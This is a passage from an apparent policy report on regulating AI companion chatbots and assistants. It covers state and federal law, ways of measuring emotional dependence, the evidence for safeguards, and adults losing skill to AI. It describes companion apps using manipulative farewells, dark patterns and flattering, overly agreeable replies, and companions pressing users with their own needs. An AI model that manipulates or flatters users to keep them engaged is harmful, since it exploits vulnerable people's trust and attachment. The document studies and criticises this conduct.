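Congress can override state laws directly, but it has so far refused to do so for AI in general. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Several Republican senators opposed it (Mintz, *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles*, 2025), and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

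The effect of a narrower federal bill on state laws depends largely on its pre-emption clause, which can set a minimum and let states go further, or replace state rules on the same subject. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which is unrelated to the EU's KIDS Act, passed the House in June 2026. Ambrose notes that it incorporates the SAFE BOTS Act, a bill on chatbots and minors. As introduced, the SAFE BOTS Act appears to bar states from regulating the matters it covers. If that clause became law, companies could argue that it replaced the states' AI notices and crisis rules for minors, and courts would have to decide whether Oregon's rule on goodbyes concerned the same matters. The AI LEAD Act, which would make AI developers liable for defective products, appears to override only state laws that conflict with it.

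Broad pre-emption looks less likely once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, because most of its support has come from Republicans and the administration. Congress could still pass a compromise in which companies accept national rules for children's chatbots in return for relief from the state laws. It would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Congress could not remove the free-speech problem, because a federal ban on simulated affection would face the same First Amendment objections as New York's.

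## Can dependence be measured, and do the required safeguards reduce it?

Researchers can measure signs of dependence on AI, but they have no accepted test for whether a particular person is dependent. They know even less about which safeguards reduce dependence. Notices that a chatbot is AI have had very little effect in experiments, although all twelve American state laws require them in some form. The evidence is better for banning manipulative farewells and making chatbots less agreeable, but nobody has shown that either reduces dependence over months.

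### Why usage figures mislead

Two people can each spend 40 minutes an evening on the same companion app, even if one is content with that and the other has tried four times to quit.

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a chatbot platform that shows how hard it is to infer dependence from usage. A more relational persona increased the number of exchanges by roughly 17%, both among people who came to socialise and among people who came to explore a subject. The second group also got about 20% more files and goals out of the service, so some of their extra conversation was probably useful. Only the people who came to socialise returned significantly more often, and even that could mean they liked the new persona rather than depended on it.

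Signs of affection are ambiguous too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, but people who already plan to talk for a long time may also be more likely to express romantic interest.

Failed attempts to stop would be a better indicator of compulsive use. In the companion case, the app's maker could count how often the man said goodnight but kept chatting, and how often he started to cancel but didn't finish. There is no similar record for the woman in the assistant case, and only a test of her writing without the assistant could show whether it has got worse.

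### What each method gets wrong

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure dependence. Many borrow from research on older technologies, and *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists one adapted from a scale for social media addiction. Questionnaires can overstate or understate dependence. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) counts "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" towards emotional dependence, so contented subscribers to Replika, which is advertised as a companion, score higher for using it as advertised. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of the 290 young adults considered themselves dependent, but they did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly described habitually delegating tasks to AI, which scales based on addiction can easily miss.

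Automated tests examine the chatbot instead of the user. *CoMPASS* and *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) both assess chatbots over several turns, and in many such tests a second model plays the user. A company can run thousands of these conversations before release. However, the simulated user may gradually stop behaving like the person it represents, a problem that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) studies in 1,200 conversations. A good score also shows that the chatbot behaved as its testers wanted, but not that anyone became less dependent.

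Human testers can check what an app does in practice. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), from Trinity College Dublin, counted 276 dark patterns in five companion apps, including "relationship" scores that unlock more intimacy. It could not confirm how far these features succeed in manipulating people.

Audits of real conversations give more direct evidence about users. Nguyen and colleagues coded 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm linked to the AI in only 10.5%. The most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which is the apps' intended use. Reporting the 63.2% figure as the rate of dependence would greatly exaggerate the problem.

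The same audit probably missed some serious cases. The coders found only one instance of compulsive return, and none of their automated detectors flagged it. This is unsurprising because compulsion usually shows in a pattern of visits rather than in a sentence. Half of the histories with usable timestamps covered only a few hours, which is far too short to show a friendship lapsing.

Controlled trials are the best way to establish cause, but they too are short. As Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, their results also depend on what people would otherwise have done. Trials are too small to reveal much about rare harm. If 0.15% of users are dependent, a trial with 1,000 typical users would include one or two dependent users.

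### OpenAI's estimate and the problem of false alarms

That percentage comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. It looks for exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave no new estimate, and the company does not appear to have published one since. The update reported more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 900 million would be 1.35 million people.

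The true number could be higher, because OpenAI can't detect neglected friendships that a user never mentions to ChatGPT. It could also be lower. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A hypothetical service has a million users, of whom 0.15% are dependent. Its detector flags 90% of the dependent users and 1% of the rest.

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
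|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the flagged users are dependent. A company that counted every flagged user as dependent would report a rate of 1.1%, more than seven times the true rate. If one user in five were dependent, 96% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors at that artificial ratio and caution that the results do not show how precise the detectors would be in ordinary use.

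False alarms matter less if the response is mild. The nearly 10,000 people flagged by mistake could ignore a pop-up, but the company could not reasonably telephone all their relatives. The detector would still be useful for comparing products. If a new version of the chatbot halved the number of dependent users, flags would fall by about 6%, which a company could easily notice in a randomised comparison of this size. Present methods are therefore much better suited to testing a design, as the proposed EU KIDS Act would require, than to identifying dependent individuals, as China's rules require.

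### The evidence for each safeguard

| Safeguard | Closest evidence | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AI notices | Randomised experiments with one conversation | Not measured, but no detectable effect on the wish to return |
| Break reminders | Gambling and social media | Unknown |
| Time limits | Social media | Unknown |
| Age checks | Tests of whether people can evade them | Unknown |
| Parental controls | Company statements | Unknown |
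| Limits on memory | One month-long trial | Little effect on attachment |
| Bans on manipulative farewells | Randomised experiments with one goodbye | Unknown, but people leave sooner |
| Less agreeable models | Randomised experiments and company tests | Unknown, but less stated wish to return |

### Notices that the user is talking to AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label modelled on the EU's disclosure duty. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it, and people felt about equally warm towards the chatbot in both cases. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI even without it. When the label also disclosed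 that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and hide this aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, on personal advice, in which 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on their trust, judgement or wish to return to the chatbot. A warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong slightly reduced trust and the wish to return, but it left people about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

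These were single conversations, so they cannot show what a notice does after repeated use. They do suggest that telling users a chatbot's purpose could work better than telling them it is an AI. A companion's notice might say that its maker earns more when customers stay attached to it, but nobody appears to have tested this. The notice's form may also matter. People who rated artificial conversations for *CompanionSim* (2026) liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots themselves mentioned being AI.

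Reminders could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that a reminder may make an isolated person feel more alone. They argue that it may also encourage people to confide in the chatbot, because people do not expect software to judge them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) links confiding in AI companions to greater dependence. The researchers also suggest that reminders might prompt suicidal thoughts, but this rests partly on one young person's final message, which is far too little evidence to estimate the risk.

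Experts also disagree about timing. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that reminders may do the most harm in those conversations. A company could test this by randomly varying when reminders appear. The three-hour interval in many state laws has no obvious basis in research.

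### Break reminders and time limits

OpenAI has added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions but has not reported whether they work. The nearest evidence comes from gambling. In a 2015 study, Auer and Griffiths compared two messages that an online slot machine displayed after 1,000 consecutive games. The simple message led 0.67% of players to stop. A fuller one that commented on their gambling led about twice as many to stop (1.39%), but more than 98% still kept playing.

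TikTok's default limit for teenagers, which they can override with a passcode, had a similarly small effect. It reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents made public through Kentucky's lawsuit. Limits that people choose for themselves seem more promising. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found that a tool for setting such limits reduced use of social media and similar apps by about 16%.

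It is uncertain whether any of this applies to chatbots. Unlike a slot machine, a companion chatbot can ask about the user's day, and someone who feels responsible for a companion may find it harder to leave. A shorter session also doesn't necessarily mean less dependence. Still, the man in the companion case might benefit from setting a bedtime that the app enforces.

### Age checks and parental controls

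An age check cannot reduce dependence by itself, because it only determines who receives the other protections. According to Ambrose, OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error by taking a selfie. Better checks would help only if the restrictions they trigger work and children don't move to an app without checks.

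OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Five months later it described families' engagement as "encouraging" without saying how many used the controls or whether their children's behaviour changed. Ambrose favours such controls mainly because families differ, a sensible reason but one supported by argument rather than trials. None of the studies described here tested whether parental controls reduce dependence on chatbots.

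### The dispute over memory

Developers regard memory as central to companionship. *ZifaMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI companions, calls memory the carrier of "emotional continuity". Users find it annoying when a companion forgets. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), 12 of 19 participants said that their companion had forgotten something, and one complained of having to "list it all over again". Users should therefore be less likely to see a companion as an old friend if its memory is erased each day.

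The same forgetting could be dangerous. Roeingh gives the example of a child who tells a chatbot one evening that she is having suicidal thoughts. If she writes the next day that she has given away her favourite things, a chatbot that remembers the first conversation has good reason to treat this as a warning. Without that memory, it might congratulate her on her generosity. She might also be unwilling to mention the suicidal thoughts again.

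The KIDS Act's safety exception would let a chatbot remember such a disclosure, but the company would have to recognise which remarks matter and would face the same problem of false alarms. It could keep a short safety record separate from the memory the companion uses for ordinary conversation. This would preserve the warning without letting the companion ask about last week's party, but the record would be extremely sensitive. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, recommends letting users control what a companion remembers. That is more suitable for ordinary details such as birthdays, because a child may want to delete a record of suicidal thoughts.

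There is little evidence that AI memory increases dependence or that it improves safety. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made little difference to attachment, and no trial has measured whether memory prevents suicides. More context does not guarantee safety, since OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations in which the company's safeguards needed strengthening. On present evidence, fear of dependence is a weak reason to switch off memory altogether, and privacy may be a better one.

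### Manipulative farewells and less agreeable models

Of the safeguards here, bans on manipulative goodbyes have the best causal support, which comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A ban should reduce unwanted delays when users try to leave, but nobody has followed users for months to see whether it also makes them less dependent.

A company could comply with a ban that applies only to goodbyes and still have its companion pressure users at other times. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their companions often expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for the companions' well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love.

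Making models less agreeable affects the whole conversation, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that it would make people less certain that they are right and less inclined to use the model again. OpenAI says that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new version followed those rules 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous one.

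These are large improvements by OpenAI's own standards. Outside clinicians also found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the company's mental-health tests. OpenAI did not report whether users saw more of their friends or felt more able to stop using the chatbot. Some users may also look for a warmer chatbot if theirs becomes more reserved.

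### The harm of sudden withdrawal

In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority acted against Replika. That same month, Replika's maker, Luka, stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users said that their partner had become a stranger. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. De Freitas and colleagues later found that users had mourned the companion as if it had lost its identity.

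Users of a general assistant reacted similarly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning", and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes another user who wished for "a chance to say goodbye". OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users but retired it in February 2026. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on a third product, Soulmate, whose closure left some users with grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

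Most of this evidence comes from people who chose to post or give interviews, so it cannot show how common severe distress was. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no published study had tested the GPT-4o protesters' claims, such as that its successors were colder. Grief also does not prove dependence, since people mourn relationships that were good for them.

Legislators should still count this distress as a harm. A law that bans simulated affection from a fixed date could cause the same kind of loss for many people at once, and the loneliest would probably suffer most. This is a good reason to phase in such restrictions, perhaps starting with new accounts, and to require notice before a companion closes or changes character. Users could also be allowed to keep their conversations. Nobody appears to have tested whether the measures would ease the loss. A ban on manipulative farewells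 would not need these measures, because companies can remove the pleading immediately and leave the companion otherwise unchanged.

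## Should the law protect adults from losing skill and judgement to AI?

There is little reason for the law to stop adults from handing their writing and decisions to AI. There is a better case for helping them notice when they are losing an ability they want to keep, and making that ability easier to recover. No law or bill in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom or China appears to do this for adults who use consumer AI products.

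### How this loss differs from emotional dependence

In the companion case, a regulator can point to a message that the app should not have sent. Nobody deceived or pressured the woman in the assistant case, and her assistant works as advertised. The man can also notice some of the harm, since he goes to bed late and sees less of his friends. The woman's loss shows only when she has to work without the assistant, such as when the service goes down or an employer asks her to write something in an interview. This seldom happens because she uses it for nearly everything.

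### Do people know what they are giving up?

Consumer law usually lets adults make bargains they understand, but people seem to misjudge even the immediate benefits of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. One group expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When other people did the tasks, AI saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower.

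People also used AI more than expected. One group predicted they would use it for 33% of the tasks, but another group, given the choice, used it for 47%. Starting with AI encouraged people to keep using it. Those who had to use it for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started without it.

These experiments concern time saved today, and participants did not have to predict what they would be able to do in two years. Choosing to use AI was not plainly irrational, because people randomly assigned to use it reported less mental effort. Researchers do not yet know whether users underestimate their future loss of skill, because they would first have to measure that loss over years.

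Overrating the AI could make matters worse. In the mathematical model from *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a person who overrates the AI hands over more and more work to it, even while he is still better at the work than the AI is. Some people regret the result. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, the young adults who considered themselves dependent described their abilities fading, and some felt like impostors. This group was also more motivated than the other participants to improve their abilities.

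If people misjudge the trade-off between AI's help and the loss of their own skill and judgement, that is a good reason to inform them, and perhaps to change a product's default settings. Such mistakes only weakly support a ban, because it would also restrict people who judge the trade-off correctly.

### Does fading skill trap people?

Someone who has lost a skill may find it hard to stop using the tool that replaced it. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who work either alone or with AI and tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the model, skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, they return to working alone only if the value of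 AI-assisted work falls below 0.32, under the model's default settings.

The gap arises because people who give up AI start again with almost no skill, and many go back to it before they become skilled enough for others to copy them. A period of low prices can therefore leave a population relying on AI even after prices rise again.

Lambiotte's result comes from equations rather than data, and it depends heavily on how fast people relearn. Doubling that speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while how fast skill fades does not affect it. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people recover their writing or judgement after years of relying on AI. Psychologists have known since the 1880s that people usually relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so the trap may be easier to escape than it looks. The main version of the model also assumes that AI-assisted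 work is equally good whoever does it, but a good writer probably gets a better letter from an assistant than a poor writer does, and so has some reason to stay good.

If Lambiotte is roughly right, people who have already lost a skill would benefit most from help with relearning it. A regulator would also need to measure more than average skill. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a related model in which a population can split into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI. Average writing ability, for example, might barely fall while a minority lost most of theirs.

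### Do companies profit from the loss?

If a company charged little until its users couldn't manage without AI and then raised its prices, they could still switch to a rival's assistant. Someone who can no longer write a difficult email without AI is a more reliable customer for the whole industry, but isn't tied to one company. This makes it less likely that any company would set out to weaken its users' skills.

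It also means that no company gains much by preventing the loss. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, see no apparent economic incentive for AI companies to address it, especially by encouraging people to use their products less. Researchers have neglected the subject too. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. Only the companies' own data could show how much they earn from users' lost skill rather than from users' satisfaction.

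### What adults are entitled to give up

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict what an adult does to protect other people, but not for the adult's own good. Later philosophers, notably Joel Feinberg, distinguished hard paternalism, which overrides a choice that someone made freely and with the facts, from soft paternalism, which intervenes only if the choice was uninformed or not really the person's own. A law that stopped AI assistants from drafting adults' emails would be hard paternalism. A requirement to offer users a mode that helps them practise would hardly be paternalism, because users could ignore the mode.

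Most people would accept that adults may choose which skills to keep. Someone who lets her French lapse, or never learns to repair a bicycle, has not been wronged. The same is true if she loses her skill at writing, provided she knows roughly what she is giving up.

Judgement is a harder case because people need it to decide which of their other abilities are worth keeping. If the woman hands her decisions to an assistant and loses confidence in her own judgement, she becomes less able to reconsider relying on the assistant. Mill made a similar exception to his defence of liberty when he denied that people should be free to sell themselves into slavery. The comparison is extreme, since the woman can still ask her brother instead of a chatbot which flat to rent. But it gives policymakers a reason to worry more about her losing judgement than about her losing the ability to write emails.

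Opponents of intervention also point out that people accepted calculators and satellite navigation. Psychiatric Times' *Are Chatbots Dumbing Us Down?* calls humans "efficient cognitive economists" who delegate mental work to save energy. But Lambiotte cites research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers. People accepted this loss because they found the tool more useful than the skill.

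Governments have required some people to maintain skills that others depend on. London still makes black-cab drivers memorise thousands of streets, and an American pilot generally needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. These rules protect passengers, so they are a precedent for testing doctors without AI, but not for protecting a private person's ability to write emails. A general AI assistant can replace several skills in one evening, whereas a calculator replaces one narrow skill. It is not known whether losing several skills together does more harm than losing each one separately.

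Using a good tool can be worthwhile even if it leads to losing a skill. Suppose the assistant saves the woman three hours a week, or about 300 hours over two years. That would be worthwhile if she could restore her writing with 40 hours of practice, but not if she never recovered it and lost a promotion. These numbers are invented, and no study provides the real ones.

The value of the skill also depends on how often the tool fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes an old problem called the automation paradox, in which a more reliable machine leaves people with less need for their skill and fewer chances to practise it. An assistant that fails once a year may therefore leave its users less prepared than one that fails every week. This hardly matters for most emails, which can wait until the service is back.

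### What the AI Act says about overreliance

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions overreliance, but mainly to protect people affected by decisions at work or in government. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* refers to "automation bias", the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Companies that supply high-risk AI must enable the people assigned to oversee it to remain aware of this tendency, and to disregard the output or stop the system. A typical overseer is an official who reviews an AI recommendation on a benefits claim. The woman in the assistant case has not been assigned to oversee AI, and an assistant that advises her on flats is not normally high-risk.

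Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They also explain why it achieves little:

- The European Commission estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, and a design that encourages automation bias does not make a system high-risk.
- Article 14 requires suppliers to make awareness possible, but people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it.
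- The duty falls on the supplier, although the bias arises where somebody uses the system, perhaps under pressure of time.
- A breach is difficult to prove, because there is often no way of knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both suppliers and the organisations that use AI systems accountable. That would improve oversight, but Article 14 would still address mistakes in particular decisions rather than changes in the overseer's own ability. The European Parliament had warned in an earlier opinion that people who trust AI over their own judgement miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills, but the recitals of the final Act do not repeat the warning. The 2026 amendments also gave companies time to prepare by postponing the rules on high-risk systems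 to December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws.

Article 4 originally required companies that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council weakened this requirement, explaining that a strict duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

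The duty covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, so OpenAI owes some support to its own employees but none to people who use ChatGPT at home. If the woman's employer had supplied her AI assistant, it would have to support her too, though a morning's training on how to check answers would probably be enough. That training addresses overreliance, but someone who checks every answer can still forget how to write. The Act lets EU countries and collective agreements protect workers further, so a union could negotiate for regular work without AI.

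### The gap in other laws

American legislators have concentrated on harms other than the loss of skill and judgement. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 state chatbot bills introduced that year, of which 16 became law. The harms it describes are delusional spirals, emotional dependence and suicide.

A model bill from EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, deliberately covers adults and all chatbots, including general assistants. But EPIC compares harmful chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails, and the woman's assistant has no such defect. Florida's suit against OpenAI comes closest to her problem, and it relies on general consumer law. None of the laws and bills described in earlier sections contains a narrow provision on adult skills, though one may exist somewhere among the many bills before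 legislatures.

### Cognitive impact assessments

CAFE proposes that companies study the cognitive effects of AI that simulates relationships before they release it to minors. It also calls for funding for long-term research and more openness about psychological design techniques. The proposal would not cover general assistants used by adults, but legislators could extend it.

A company might randomly give some volunteers an assistant that writes whole drafts and others one that asks them for a first attempt. After a year, the company would test how well both groups write without help. It would need about 3,100 people to complete the trial to have a good chance of detecting a small difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a start-up could not, so the duty should depend on a product's number of users.

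The main objection to these assessments is delay, because companies replace their models every few months and a product might have changed completely before the results arrived. Regulators could let companies release a product first and test it afterwards, since people's habits of delegation probably change more slowly than the models do. CAFE favours assessments partly because they produce knowledge instead of restricting speech. That advantage would shrink if a government used the results to dictate what an assistant may write.

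### A right to cognitive integrity

The Centre for Future Generations wants to protect "cognitive integrity", meaning people's capacity to direct their own attention, decisions, critical thinking and emotions, and to act on their own goals. It would base this protection on existing rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including mental integrity and freedom of thought. Legislators could cite those rights to justify limits on design, and courts could use them to interpret vague words such as "manipulative". The protection would include adults, because they also have weaknesses that AI can exploit.

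The Centre acknowledges that the relevant Charter rights do not directly bind companies and that courts have not yet turned them into enforceable standards for AI. New legislation would have to set those standards, and companies would face years of uncertainty while courts interpreted it.

The idea fits manipulation much better than it fits the case of the woman and her assistant. The woman wanted her emails written, and nobody steered her towards that goal. The Centre objects when technology replaces a person's capacities, but if that included replacement at her own request, a company could violate her rights by doing what she asked. CAFE's version, which it calls cognitive liberty or mental self-determination, has the same problem, because deciding for oneself includes deciding to delegate. CAFE also warns that letting governments judge which AI conversations deserve protection would give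 them a powerful censorship tool.

### Learning modes and optional friction

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that assistants sometimes ask users questions instead of answering at once. They instructed DeepSeek V3.2 to balance users' requests against protecting their cognitive abilities. When asked for a recipe, it responded with questions that might prompt a user to check the fridge. Chalkidis and Søgaard call this a toy example and say that researchers still need to test the effects. Developers could also reward such behaviour during training.

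OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already offer learning modes that guide users much like the tutor Bastani and colleagues tested. But explanations alone may not be enough to build lasting skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), AI helped people judge news during conversations but did not build it.

A company could also make help slightly harder to get. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports an experiment that varied the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles, and people asked more often when it cost less. Those who put more effort into reasoning for themselves gained more ability, but the experiment did not assign that effort, so it may not have caused the gain. A delay of a few seconds would probably achieve little, because in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, people who had the choice used AI for 38% of easy tasks even though it made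 those tasks slower.

Friction makes users slower and their work worse now, in return for skill later. *Managing the Human Fallback* treats this as an investment by employers, who accept lower output while a worker learns. An employer might hesitate if the worker could take the skill to a competitor, but a consumer who accepts the slower, worse work keeps the skill herself. She is well placed to decide whether that is worthwhile, as long as she knows about the skill she could lose.

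One objection is that people who depend most on finished answers will switch the friction off if it is optional and move to another assistant if it is compulsory. That would defeat a rule meant to change everyone's behaviour, but it matters less if the aim is to help people who want to keep a skill, such as the dependent young adults who wanted to improve their abilities. A law could require large assistants to offer a learning mode and remember the user's choice for each kind of task, so that the woman could keep writing to her friends herself and delegate her insurance claims.

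Chalkidis and Søgaard think enforced quotas are also necessary, because people can ignore suggestions. But a user could delegate a lot of work before reaching the quota, as a child could before reaching California's time limits.

### Signals of uncertainty and portable data

Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* asks that AI in financial services communicate its confidence honestly and let people opt out. The same requirements could apply to general assistants. If the woman's assistant flagged its answer about the notice period in her tenancy agreement as uncertain, she would have a reason to read the agreement. The company would have to test whether its model's stated confidence matched how often it was right, and users would have to put up with more qualifications in the answers.

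Such signals would reduce overreliance, but they could deepen cognitive dependence by showing people which answers they can accept without thinking. For similar reasons, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues against judging AI only by its accuracy. Confidence is also hard to define for questions with no checkable answer, such as whether to change jobs.

EU data-protection law already gives people a right to obtain personal data they have provided to a company and move it to another. Supporters of stronger portability expect it to increase competition. A user could take her conversations and preferences to a new assistant, though companies would have to pay to build compatible formats and a very private archive might leak. Portability would make it easier to switch assistants, but it wouldn't directly help her manage without one, because she can't export a skill. It might help indirectly if a writing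 course could use her old emails to identify what she had stopped doing for herself.

### Rules for schools

Schools can decide which skills pupils should acquire, withhold AI while they practise, and test them without it, which would be intrusive if done to adults. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of more than 600 people in which Gerlich found less critical thinking among those who depended more on AI, particularly younger people. Gerlich recommends teaching that encourages critical engagement with AI. The survey cannot show that AI caused the difference, but schools have good reason to teach critical thinking anyway.

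The EU's 2026 amendments mention an AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education, which the Commission and national governments "could take into account". The framework is guidance on understanding AI and does not require pupils to practise without it. Requiring such practice would take up teachers' time, because they would have to supervise and mark more writing in class. Pupils would still use AI at home, and a school that banned it entirely might leave them badly prepared for jobs that require it.

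School rules would come too late for the woman in the assistant case, who learned to write before she had an assistant. An optional test might be more useful for adults like her. Every few months, an assistant could offer her a writing exercise to do unaided and compare the result with her last one. She could then decide whether the time she was saving was worth any loss of skill.
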